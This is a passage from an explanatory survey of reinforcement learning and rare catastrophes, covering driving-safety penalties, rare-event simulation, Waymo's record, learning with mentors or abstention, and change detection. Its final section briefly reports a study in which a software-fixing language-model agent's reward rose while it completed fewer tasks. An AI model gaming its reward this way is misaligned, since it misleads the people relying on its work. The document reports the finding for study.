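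It is unclear whether any operator uses such an agent on a live grid, but RTE runs the competitions, and staff at RTE and the Dutch operator TenneT helped write some of the studies. Much of this research is meant to produce agents that advise people in control rooms rather than replace them. In the 2021 competition, agents earned extra points for calling a human operator shortly before a failure, and a limit on alarms kept them from calling too often. According to *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), people must be able to check an agent's recommendations before relying on them when the stakes are high, which is a separate challenge from performing well on the benchmarks.

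## Driverless cars: learning from crashes that almost never happen

A car merging into a roundabout has to choose at every moment whether to brake or accelerate, but the goal is to complete the whole merge successfully. Shalev-Shwartz, Ben-Zrihem and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term Planning by Short-term Prediction*, use this example to show why driving needs a long-run objective. Such an objective should also teach a car to avoid crashes, but a competent driver crashes so rarely that the car may never experience one in training. The simulated grids had two outages a day, whereas a car may have to learn from a crash that happens once in a billion manoeuvres.

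### A penalty large enough to matter

In *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argue that a car can't learn to be safe just by maximising its average reward. Suppose it is learning to overtake. An attempt without a crash earns a reward between −1 and 1, higher for a smooth, successful overtake than for staying in lane. A crash has probability p and a reward of −r, so crashes lower the average reward by pr.

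If the probability of a crash, p, is one in a billion and the penalty for a crash, r, is 1,000, crashes lower the average reward by only a millionth. A reckless policy that completes slightly more overtakes would then score higher than a careful one. For crashes to matter about as much as everything else, pr has to be about 1, so the penalty has to be about 1/p, or one billion. To be sure of preventing crashes, the penalty has to be much larger than that.

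A penalty of a billion is not absurd. If completing an overtake is worth one cent to a passenger and a fatal crash costs $10 million, the crash really is a billion times as important. The problem is what the penalty does to the variance, which is the average squared reward minus the square of the average reward. Crashes alone add pr² to the average squared reward, and the average reward can't be further from zero than pr + (1 − p), so

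Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

With p at 10⁻⁹ and r at 10⁹, the first term is one billion and the second is about 4. Without crashes, the variance would be at most 1. Estimating the average reward with a standard error of 0.1 would therefore take about 100 billion attempts, compared with at most 100 if crashes were impossible. Making the penalty ten times as large would multiply the variance by 100.

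The effect on training is the same as in the plant's 100-day trials. Most batches of attempts contain no crash, so they don't train the policy to avoid one. A batch that does contain a crash makes crashes look far more common than they are.

A common way to reduce variance is to subtract a baseline, such as the usual reward, from each result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that the baseline would be just as hard to estimate. They add that if a crash has probability p, the learner needs 1/p attempts on average to see one, and conclude that the solution has to come from the system's design instead of better numerical methods.

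The argument is sound for a learner that encounters crashes only at their natural rate and learns nothing from near misses. Much of the work described below avoids at least one of these conditions.

### Safety rules outside the policy

In their own solution, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the learned policy only to choose what they call "Desires" and do not rely on it to keep the car safe. The Desires are a target speed, a position across the lanes, and a label for each nearby vehicle that specifies whether the car should give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of its path.

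A separate planner, which involves no learning, turns the Desires into a path for the next second, made of ten points 0.1 seconds apart. It gives each possible path a penalty for how badly it fits the Desires. For example, if the car has to give way, it should reach the crossing point at least 0.5 seconds after the other vehicle, so a path that gets there only 0.2 seconds later has a penalty of 0.3. The planner then picks the path with the lowest penalty among those that obey a set of fixed rules. The path can't leave the roadway or come close to where the planner predicts another vehicle will be at about the same time.

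The planner can weigh the penalty for arriving too early against speed or comfort, but it must always follow the rules. If breaking a rule only incurred a penalty, however large, a big enough gain could outweigh it. Because the rules deal with crashes, the learner doesn't need a penalty of one billion, and its rewards can stay between −1 and 1.

The researchers demonstrated this on a "double merge", where vehicles enter a stretch of road from both sides and many have to cross to the opposite side. The policy first imitated human drivers and then practised in a simulator. The researchers split the simulated drivers into two groups and trained one against the other, swapping roles over ten rounds. They report no crash rate, and they call the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment because it used proprietary software and data.

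Fixed rules also have weaknesses. They depend on the car's sensors and on its predictions of what other drivers will do, and they have to look far enough ahead. A car travelling at 16 metres per second takes two seconds to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so a rule that checked only the next second could let it get too close to an obstacle to stop in time. This is the horizon effect from chess, and a rule can avoid it by including the stopping distance. As with the N-1 check on electricity grids, somebody also has to decide in advance which dangers the rules will cover.

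### Searching for crashes in simulation

A simulator can produce crashes more often than they happen in real traffic. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* introduces Accelerated Policy Evaluation (APE), which treats the car's surroundings as an opponent that tries to cause a crash. Unlike the attacks on KataGo, APE has to account for how likely each of the opponent's actions would be in normal traffic, so it uses importance weights to correct for the difference in frequency.

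Suppose the car under test is turning left and an oncoming driver either speeds up, which happens 1% of the time, or doesn't. If the driver speeds up, the chance of a crash is 1 in 10,000, and otherwise it is 1 in 10 million. The overall crash probability is about 1.1 in a million. APE learns these values by temporal-difference learning, and sets the new probability of each action to its normal probability multiplied by

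(crash probability after the action) / (crash probability before it)

The simulated driver now speeds up 91% of the time instead of 1%, so the weight for speeding up is 0.01/0.91, or 0.011. Multiplying this by the crash probability of 1 in 10,000 gives 1.1 in a million. The weight for not speeding up is about 11, and multiplying that by the crash probability of 1 in 10 million also gives 1.1 in a million. Every sample gives the right answer, so the estimate has no variance. In practice, APE has to learn the crash probabilities as it goes, so it only approaches this ideal.

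In one test, a car turned left across the path of one other vehicle. The true crash rate was 1.7 in a million, so ordinary simulation would need about 1.76 million attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. With APE, three quarters of the simulated attempts ended in a crash, and the estimate of the crash rate settled after about 1,000 attempts. The simulated driver had learned to accelerate early and then drive normally.

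The final estimates were still rough, averaging about 2.8 in a million over five runs with a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million. A method that always estimated zero would have scored better on a measure that combines bias and variance, and one rival method effectively did that. The rival caused crashes even more often than APE, but it probably explored only some of the ways a crash could happen. An estimate of zero is more dangerous than a rough one if somebody uses it to decide whether a car is ready for the road.

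Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe the same approach more generally in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*. The opponent can control anything random in the environment, such as a pedestrian's movements or errors in the car's sensors. The estimate is unbiased as long as every possible failure has some chance of appearing in the simulation. Corso and colleagues calculate that ordinary sampling would need 100 billion runs to estimate a failure rate of one in a billion to within about 10%, which matches the figure from the overtaking example.

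As with the rare language-model outputs, "some chance" isn't enough in practice if that chance is tiny. Corso and colleagues tested their methods on a controller that balances a pendulum, which can fall to the left or the right. With one search policy, their better method tended to find falls in only one direction, and its estimate of the failure rate was about half the true value. With two search policies, each specialised in one direction, the average error fell to 10%. A car on a street can fail in many more ways than a pendulum, and early trials suggested that the methods stop working when the opponent has to control many things at once.

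Like REASA in the telecommunications network, these methods need the true probabilities, which here means knowing how other road users normally behave. They only measure how often a finished policy crashes and don't make it safer. The APE paper doesn't train the policy on the crashes it finds, but leaves that to future work.

### Imitation plus reinforcement on hard cases

Researchers at Waymo, the driverless taxi company, trained a policy on difficult situations directly. Their starting point in Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, is that imitating human drivers works well in common situations but gives a policy little guidance in dangerous ones, because the recordings contain so few of them. Their method adds a reward for safety to the imitation objective:

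maximise E[Σ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E[log π(a | s)]

The first term is the usual discounted reward. The second is larger when the policy π gives a high probability to the actions that human drivers took, and λ sets the weight on imitation. Both terms guide the policy in common situations, but the reward is the main influence in unusual ones.

The reward has two parts. One is 0 while the car is at least a metre from other vehicles and falls to −1 at contact. The other is 0 while the car is at least a metre inside the road, −1 at the edge and −2 a metre beyond it. The worst penalty per step is therefore only about 3. The reward also penalises near misses, so the learner gets a warning before the car hits something or leaves the road. This worked better than a reward of −1 for a collision or leaving the road and 0 otherwise.

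A small penalty is enough partly because failures are common in this training data. The data came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A second model, trained on about 86,000 labelled examples, estimated how likely Waymo's planning software was to have a collision or near miss when it drove each segment again in simulation. Lu and colleagues could then train and test on the hardest segments. If a policy fails in 4% of them, 1/p is only 25.

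The table compares four methods after training on the hardest 10% of segments. Open-loop imitation trains the policy to copy individual human actions, while closed-loop imitation also trains it in the simulator, where its mistakes affect what happens next. Failure means colliding or leaving the road, and progress is the distance covered compared with the human driver.

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress, all segments |
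|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined method failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation. On the full set it did no better, and it covered less distance, so some of the extra safety may have come from driving more slowly. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the car much less safe.

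The simulator probably made the combined method look somewhat worse than it was. Other vehicles repeated their recorded movements, so if the car slowed down where the human driver hadn't, the vehicle behind could drive into it. In a sample of 40 failures by the combined method, 15 were of this kind, compared with 6 of 40 for closed-loop imitation. But the combined method also had 7 collisions after wrongly changing lanes, while closed-loop imitation had none.

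The reinforcement learning here gave little weight to events far ahead. The discount factor was 0.92. If each step lasted a fifteenth of a second, as in the recordings, a collision one second away kept 29% of its weight and one three seconds away kept 2%. That is enough time to swerve or brake, but not to plan a route around trouble. The study shows that rewards can help a policy in situations where human examples are scarce. However, its failure rate of 2.59% in ten-second segments is almost no help in estimating how the policy would handle crashes that happen once in a million miles.

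### Learning to drive by self-play

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy that Apple researchers trained without human examples. Simulated road users learned by driving among one another on eight maps with 136 km of road. The simulator, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 simulated worlds at once, each with up to 150 vehicles. A full training run covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. It cost under $8,000, or less than $5 per million km.

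In Gigaflow, one neural network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. In Go, self-play left blind spots because both players shared the same habits. Gigaflow reduces this risk by giving each road user a different reward, with random weights on reaching a destination, avoiding collisions, staying in lane and obeying signals. Some drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. Each road user observes only its own weights, so it has to cope with drivers whose intentions it doesn't know.

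As the policy improves, most of its experience becomes uneventful. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore filter samples by the advantage of each action, which is how much better or worse it turned out than the value function predicted. A car driving straight down an empty road has an advantage close to zero, so it has almost no effect on the next update. The method discards up to 80% of the samples this way and trains on the rest. This saves computation, which makes it practical to simulate enough driving for crashes to occur, but unlike importance sampling, it doesn't create extra crashes.

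Some skills appeared only after a great deal of training. In one test, an obstruction forced several lanes of traffic to merge into one. After about 3 million km of training, cars in the far lane still got through only some of the time. After about 90 million km, all of them got through reliably. In another test, the policy changed its route because of an obstruction 156 metres ahead. A policy with a horizon of one second would miss long-run decisions like these.

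The finished policy beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks, although it had not trained on any of them. On one, based on Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios. The researchers reviewed every collision and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a simulated vehicle drove into the car or the scenario began with a collision already under way.

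In simulation, the policy drove more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. Human drivers in the United States average 829,000 km per police-reported crash, according to the paper. This doesn't show that the policy is safer than people, because every vehicle in the test used the same policy, set to put safety first, and the researchers had reduced the random errors in how vehicles moved. The policy also received the positions of nearby vehicles directly instead of finding them with cameras. The test is closer to KataGo playing itself than to driving in a city. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that claims about real roads will have to wait for methods that transfer the policy out of simulation.

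Even so, the result weakens the claim that learning from rare crashes is hopeless. An untrained policy crashes constantly, so it can start learning from crashes after little driving. Even at one incident every 3 million km, a run of 1.6 billion km would contain more than 500 incidents. Brute force still has a limit, because crashes 1,000 times rarer would probably not occur at all in a run of that length.

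Later work has been more cautious. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tried to reproduce Gigaflow's results with a different simulator and several changes to the training, as a step towards using such a policy in Tartu, Estonia. Its models did not perform as well as Gigaflow's. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) warn that policies trained only by self-play can learn driving conventions that work among themselves but not with human drivers. They propose adding a little human data. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) addresses the lack of camera input by training on simulated images, though it replaces reinforcement learning with a form of imitation.

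### Waymo on familiar and altered roads

Waymo's taxis have now driven far enough on real roads to give a good estimate of how often they injure people. Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) reports the company's finding that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had. According to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026), the company puts the reduction at 82%. Together, these figures imply about 185 injury crashes instead of roughly 1,030.

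Loupia advises some caution about the method, and the company produced the figures itself, but an independent study reached a similar conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes why Waymo had to take its driverless cars off freeways in November 2026. On November 5, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from running driverless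 cars on the state's freeways. Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too, but kept operating on ordinary streets.

Waymo said the episodes on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions and were largely isolated, but the DMV saw a pattern. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May, and in June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen times its cars had entered closed freeway work zones. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that, according to the DMV, the problem had continued despite an earlier restriction and the corrective steps that followed.

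The safety figures and the ban are compatible. Driving into a closure without hitting anyone doesn't count as an injury crash, so it doesn't affect the 82%. Even injuries in closures might barely change the average. Suppose one mile in 10,000 runs through a closed work zone, and the risk of an injury crash there is 100 times the usual risk. Waymo's overall rate would rise by only 1% and the reduction would still round to 82%, even though the people working in those zones would face 100 times the usual risk.

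So the 82% is good evidence about roads like the ones Waymo's cars usually drive on, but much weaker evidence about roads that have just changed. If closures became ten times as common, the average in this example would get about 9% worse even if the software stayed the same.

Neither the low injury rate nor the freeway incidents can be attributed to reinforcement learning. Waymo's researchers have published work that uses reinforcement learning, but their papers don't show how the company trains the software in its taxis or which part of that software failed.

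*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy to a new city by self-play on that city's map. This helps with changes to the road that the company knows about and has time to retrain for, but a closure that workers set up overnight may not be on any map. A fixed rule against entering closed lanes would not be enough either, because the car has to recognise that a lane is closed before it can obey the rule. Potter reports that the DMV wants proof that Waymo's driverless cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lets them back on freeways.

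## Unfamiliar conditions: when the first mistake cannot be undone

Hopper is a simulated one-legged robot that earns more reward the more closely its speed matches a target. In *Adaptive Online Planning for Continual Lifelong Learning*, Lu, Mordatch and Abbeel (2019) changed the target from time to time without signalling the change to the robot. When the target rose in one run, TD3, a standard learning algorithm, drove the robot towards the new speed and made it fall over. The simulator did not put the robot back on its foot, as it would in ordinary training. Hopper has trouble getting up, so it could learn little more about hopping.

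Over five runs, TD3 earned an average of 0.23 per step when the target never changed, 0.40 when the robot could see it change, and −2.42 when the change was hidden. Every algorithm had a perfect model of the current world, which the researchers updated after each change, so ignorance of physics did not cause the drop. A planner that searched ahead with this model, but ignored everything beyond its horizon, earned −0.30. It matched the target speed closely but kept falling, much as early chess programs ran into losses just beyond their search depth. The researchers' own algorithm earned 0.48. It uses a learned value function to score the end of each plan, and plans further ahead when that function looks unreliable.

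A real robot in unfamiliar conditions has no perfect model. It may also have no record of relevant failures, and then it can't avoid disaster by remembering old failures or extrapolating from moderate losses.

### Why standard guarantees tolerate a disaster

Most theoretical guarantees in this field limit regret, the reward lost compared with the best available policy. Under these guarantees, the average regret per step falls towards zero as the learner continues, so early mistakes hardly affect the long-run average. If the plant's owner runs the machines hard for 100 days to see what happens, the expected regret is 400, or only 0.04 a day over 10,000 days.

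If the first failure closes the plant for good, the same trial has a 9.5% chance of ending the business, after which the owner loses the 9 a day that maintenance would have earned. The expected regret stays at about 0.86 a day however long the owner waits.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe how standard theory excludes mistakes that cannot be undone. Some guarantees assume that the learner periodically returns to the start, and others that it can get from any state to any other. A less obvious way to exclude such mistakes is to compare the learner with the best policy from whatever state it has reached. By that standard, an owner whose plant has closed performs as well as possible, because every available choice earns nothing.

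Without such assumptions, no learner can guarantee a good result. Plaut and colleagues show this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the learner can't tell in advance which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per step, even the best guess has an expected regret of half the total number of steps. To do better, the learner needs prior knowledge, a way to recover, or somebody to ask.

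### How much help is enough?

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. Each step has some probability of passing without a catastrophe, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these probabilities. A 99.9% chance of surviving each day gives only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 days, so the total risk has to be small, not just the average risk per step. The learner never observes the probabilities, because in reality people see only whether a disaster happened.

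Plaut and colleagues prove that if a learner asks its mentor about only a vanishing share of its decisions, it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in some environments, even though the mentor would never cause one.

The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the learner find it in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million decisions, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and is wrong in about half of them. The paper limits how quickly danger can rise within a section, so a wrong action has an average risk of disaster of only 1 in 40,000. But the learner takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding disaster is about 1 in 77,000.

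The result is much better when the mentor follows a rule that is simple enough to learn. A mentor who slows the plant above one fixed temperature is easy to imitate, whereas one with 10,000 unrelated rules is not. For learnable rules, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that works roughly as follows:

1. Keep a collection of possible rules. Ask the mentor at random times, and give less weight to rules that disagree with the answers.
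2. In each new situation, let this collection propose an action.
3. Find the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor chose that action. If it is further away than a threshold ε, ask the mentor and follow the answer. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The safety guarantee depends on an assumption called local generalisation. If the mentor chose an action in one situation, using it in another at distance d adds at most Ld to the risk, where L is a fixed number. A mistake in a familiar situation therefore adds at most Lε. Since step 1 keeps mistakes rare and step 3 limits the risk each one adds, the total extra risk is small.

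How quickly the risk shrinks depends on n, the number of measurements that describe a situation, and T, the planned number of decisions. In the 2025 version, the limits on the extra risk and on the share of decisions that need a question both shrink roughly as

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

ignoring constants and a logarithm. With one measurement, the limit on questions is about 10% for 10,000 decisions and 1% for 100 million. With ten measurements, reaching 10% takes about 10²² decisions. These are worst-case limits, so a learner might do better, but they offer little reassurance about a robot with a camera.

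The risk also doesn't fall during a single run, because it is a running total that can only grow. The learner sets its threshold at the start according to T, so a longer run means a stricter test of familiarity. The learner then asks more questions overall, but on a smaller share of its decisions.

### Earning reward as well

A learner can avoid disaster by never doing anything useful. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues proved that their learner also gets nearly as much reward as the mentor, even in environments with irreversible changes and infinitely many states. They compare the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have received from the same starting point. A learner that closes the plant on the first day therefore falls further behind for every day the mentor would have kept it open.

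The proof separates the reward lost by reaching worse states from the reward lost by choosing worse actions in a given state. The learner never sees the risks, so its behaviour can't depend on them. The safety guarantee therefore holds at once for every kind of risk that satisfies local generalisation, including the risk of drifting into states that the mentor would have avoided.

Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for irreversible environments with infinitely many states. Earlier guarantees covered environments with finitely many states, where a learner with enough time can ask about every one. The new method is guaranteed only to perform nearly as well as its mentor, while one of the earlier methods, published by Kosoy in 2019, can do better than the mentor. Kosoy's method reaches the best possible long-run reward if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes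 takes the best one.

### Doing nothing when the risk is unknown

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with a safe option. At each step, the learner can either abstain, which always gives a reward of 0, or commit to running an existing policy, which gives a reward of at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy works well in one familiar situation, and its average reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that situation. When the learner abstains, it doesn't find out what reward it would have received by committing.

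A learner in this model needs to be cautious. Suppose that, for every r above 1, the distance from the familiar situation exceeds r with probability 1/r. Extreme situations are rare, but common enough to make the average distance infinite. A learner that always commits on its first step, as many algorithms do in order to try every option once, can then have infinite expected regret.

But caution is not always enough. Suppose a learner has 1,000 decisions to make, all at a distance of 1,000, and L is 1. Committing might earn 1 every time or lose 999 every time. Testing once could lose 999, and never testing could miss a total gain of 1,000. Liaw and Plaut prove that if situations become more remote in this way as the number of decisions grows, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret falls towards zero.

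Their own algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar situation, with a radius equal to the natural logarithm of the number of decisions. It always abstains outside the region. Inside, it divides situations into small bins and commits in each one until the results show that committing there is harmful.

For example, suppose a learner decides every minute whether to run a plant or leave it idle. Running earns 1 − 0.5|x| on average, where x is the difference in degrees from the usual temperature, so the average is positive only within 2 degrees of usual. Individual results have a standard deviation of 1. The learner isn't given this formula, only the fact that one degree can change the average by at most 0.5. For a million decisions, or about two years, the trusted region extends 13.8 degrees in each direction and each bin is 0.01 degrees wide.

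| Difference from usual temperature | Average result of running | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | Gain of 0.5 | Keeps running the plant |
| 2.2 degrees | Loss of 0.1 | Keeps running it, because the evidence stays too weak |
| 6 degrees | Loss of 2 | Stops after about 29 attempts in each bin |
| 100 degrees | Loss of 49 | Never runs it |

No attempt has an expected loss of more than about 6, so the learner makes many tolerable mistakes but avoids ruinous ones. With a standard confidence margin and temperatures spread evenly across the region, it loses about 0.13 per decision compared with the best policy. A plant that never ran would lose only 0.07, so two years is too short for learning to be worthwhile in this example, even though the guarantee is sound. Over a billion decisions at the same temperatures, the learner's loss falls to about 0.003.

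In general, Liaw and Plaut prove that the total regret grows no faster than

T^((n+1)/(n+2)) (ln T)^(n+1) + T × P(distance ≥ ln T)

up to a constant. The second term is the possible cost of abstaining in remote situations where committing would have been fine. For any fixed distribution of situations, the average regret falls towards zero, although it may do so very slowly if remote situations are common. The proof requires situations to be independent draws from one distribution, so it doesn't cover a world that drifts. Liaw and Plaut also point out that none of the losses in their model is permanent in the strict sense. Any loss becomes affordable if the run is long enough, whereas a closed plant stays closed.

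### Absent mentors and dangerous inaction

The mentor guarantees only measure an agent against its mentor, so they don't ensure safety if the mentor is unsafe. If the mentor has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster each day, a perfect imitator has a 63% chance of causing one within 1,000 days, even though its regret is zero. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that where none exists it may be better not to build the system. This is reasonable for a surgical robot, which already works alongside doctors. But Liaw and Plaut note that providing a human supervisor for every deployed system may become impractical as the number of systems grows.

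Mentors can also be too slow. The theory assumes that the answer arrives before the learner has to act, but a car travelling at 16 metres per second covers 32 metres in the two seconds a mentor spends thinking. The fusion controller at DIII-D predicted only 25 milliseconds ahead, so no person could have advised it in time.

A more basic difficulty is knowing when to ask for help. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, judging similarity by size alone would be dangerously wrong. The learner needs to recognise when nothing in its record is close to the current situation, though it doesn't need a complete description of what makes situations similar. A program's confidence is a poor substitute for this. KataGo put its chance of winning above 99% in games that it was about to lose,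 so a version that asked for help only when its confidence was low would not have asked.

A policy that abstains doesn't have to wait for an answer, but abstaining works only if doing nothing is safe. An idle plant may lose nothing, but a car that stops on a freeway can cause a crash, and a grid operator can't stop supplying power whenever conditions look strange.

Sometimes the disaster will happen unless somebody prevents it. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of melting down each minute until somebody enters the right shutdown code. There are a million possible codes, and each attempt takes a minute. The mentor can recognise the right code but can't work it out. If the mentor tries codes in random order, the reactor has about a 90% chance of melting down first. A learner that imitates the mentor has the same chance, again with zero regret, and one that abstains is certain to see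 a meltdown eventually. But a learner that can narrow the list to ten codes and show them to the mentor needs at most ten minutes, during which the risk of a meltdown is 0.01%.

This learner must be better than its mentor at finding a plan, but the mentor only needs to be good at judging one. Mathematical guarantees are possible in such cases and require less of the mentor. The mentor must take the right step at least some of the time and avoid permanent losses once the danger has passed, but it may accept a small risk of such losses while the danger lasts. The learner also needs a list of possible worlds that includes the real one, which is a strong assumption in unfamiliar conditions.

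Whether to act, ask or wait therefore depends on how much harm waiting would do, so a rule that always prefers inaction is safe for the idle plant but disastrous for the reactor.

### Detecting a change that leaves no visible sign

A learner can ask for help or abstain when a situation looks unfamiliar, but some changes, such as a rise in the plant's failure rate, show up only in the results. Old results can also become misleading, as Run and Ding (2026) stress in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of agents that adapt by rereading their own history.

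Even one unannounced change makes learning harder. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, study a learner that only needs an option whose average reward is above a chosen threshold. In a fixed world where such an option exists, its total shortfall below the threshold can stay under a constant limit, however long it continues. If the world may change once at an unknown time, the shortfall has to grow with the logarithm of the number of decisions, T. With L − 1 changes, it grows as

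L log T

Going from a million decisions to a billion raises log T by only half, so this loss is modest. But the model limits average rewards to between 0 and 1, so no single test can be a disaster.

A common approach is to run an ordinary learning algorithm and restart it when a change is detected. MASTER, the leading method that needs no advance information about the changes, restarts the algorithm when rewards fall further than its theoretical guarantee would allow if the environment had not changed. Such guarantees are usually very loose, so rewards have to fall very far to trigger a restart.

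Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) calculated in *DARLING* that, when the states and actions fit in a table, MASTER would need at least 1.442 × 10¹⁹ episodes before its alarm could sound. That would take more than 450,000 years at a million episodes a second, and their tests lasted 50,000 episodes.

Gerogiannis and colleagues also found an error in the proof of MASTER's regret guarantee. MASTER uses independent random draws to schedule several copies of the learning algorithm. One step of the proof calculates the probability of these draws on the condition that another event has happened, but uses their original probabilities, which that event changes. Similarly, if you toss two fair coins and at least one lands heads, the chance that the first landed heads is two thirds, not one half. They report that removing the condition doesn't give the claimed probability either, and they know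 of no way to repair the proof. The guarantee depends on this step, so it currently has no valid proof.

Their own method, DARLING, tests for changes directly. In occasional probing episodes, it chooses actions at random instead of following the learned policy. It records the reward and the next state for each combination of state, action and step, and restarts the learning algorithm if a statistical test detects a shift in any of these records. It never uses the probing results to train the policy. In ten simulated environments, some with an average of 659 changes over the 50,000 episodes, DARLING earned more total reward than every other method tested, including MASTER.

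DARLING's guarantee requires random actions to reach every state with at least some minimum probability. Some condition of this kind is unavoidable, because a learner can't detect a change in a state it never visits. If one of the states is a disaster, the learner has to keep risking it. In these tests, a bad episode ended and the next one began, so taking that risk did little harm.

The plant example shows what such checks can cost when failures are real. Suppose the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 and a repair costs 5,000, so the owner has chosen maintenance. A supplier then improves a part, which may have cut the failure rate to 1 in 10,000. If it has, running the plant hard would earn 0.5 a day more than maintenance. But the owner can't tell from a record of safe days under maintenance, because maintenance prevents failures at either rate.

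As before, the owner would have to run the plant hard for 2,995 days to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at the old rate. If the rate hasn't changed, this test costs about 12,000 in expected profit. If the part is better, the owner would need about 66 years of higher profits to gain that much. And if a failure closes the plant for good and the rate hasn't changed, the test has a 95% chance of closing it. The owner would do better to look for other evidence, such as wear on the machines or the records of other plants that use the part.

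### Disasters in a world that has not changed

A "black swan" is a rare, high-risk event that takes people by surprise. *A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) proposes that some black swans arise in a fixed world because people misjudge probabilities and values. It argues that the common explanation for unforeseen disasters, a changing world, is therefore incomplete. In the paper's definition, people treat the event as impossible although it has a small probability, and they overestimate the reward that comes with it.

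The plant's owner could make this mistake without any change in the machines. If the owner believes that failures never happen, hard running appears to earn 10 a day instead of 5. A simulator built on that belief contains no failures, so a learner can learn it perfectly and still choose the wrong policy. *A Hypothesis on Black Swan in Unchanging Environments* (2024), a talk by Lee and colleagues on the same work, emphasises that a gap remains even when the learner makes no estimation error. Its minimum size depends on how badly people misjudge rewards, how many events they wrongly consider impossible, and how likely those events are.

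Lee and colleagues prove that misjudgement doesn't change the best choice in a single decision whose reward follows directly from the action, as long as people still rank the rewards correctly. They also prove that the best choice can change with only three states and two steps, even if people judge every reward accurately, because misjudged probabilities can change how people weigh several possible outcomes against each other.

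The real-world evidence is weaker than the mathematics. The main example is the 2008 bankruptcy of the investment bank Lehman Brothers. The paper argues that only investors' perception of the bank changed in the last 72 hours, while its official capacity to absorb losses stayed at 11.7%. But a bank needs investors to keep lending to it, so their loss of confidence was a real change in the bank's situation and made it more likely to fail.

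As another example, they say most people would pay 15 to insure against a 1% chance of losing 1,000, although the expected loss is only 10. These people may be overestimating a rare danger instead of ignoring it. They may also have judged the probability correctly but dislike large losses, which would not be a mistake.

Whether a disaster comes from a changed world or a misjudged one also depends on the period considered. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that any black swan counts as happening in a fixed world if the period is short enough. This makes the hypothesis hard to test as a general claim about where disasters come from.

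The distinction between a changed failure rate and a wrong assumption is still useful for choosing a remedy. If the failure rate has risen, the owner needs newer data. If the owner has always assumed a rate of zero, a change detector will not raise an alarm, because the rate has not changed, and retraining in the same simulator will produce the same policy. Somebody has to check the assumed rate against outside evidence, such as failures at similar plants, before the first failure occurs.

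## Language-model agents: when long-run optimisation is itself the danger

To work through a task, a language-model agent writes a command, software runs it, and the agent reads the result before writing the next one. In *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained such an agent to fix faults in real software projects. With one way of adding up the rewards, the agent's total reward kept rising while it finished fewer and fewer of its tasks.

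### Rewards for steps instead of results

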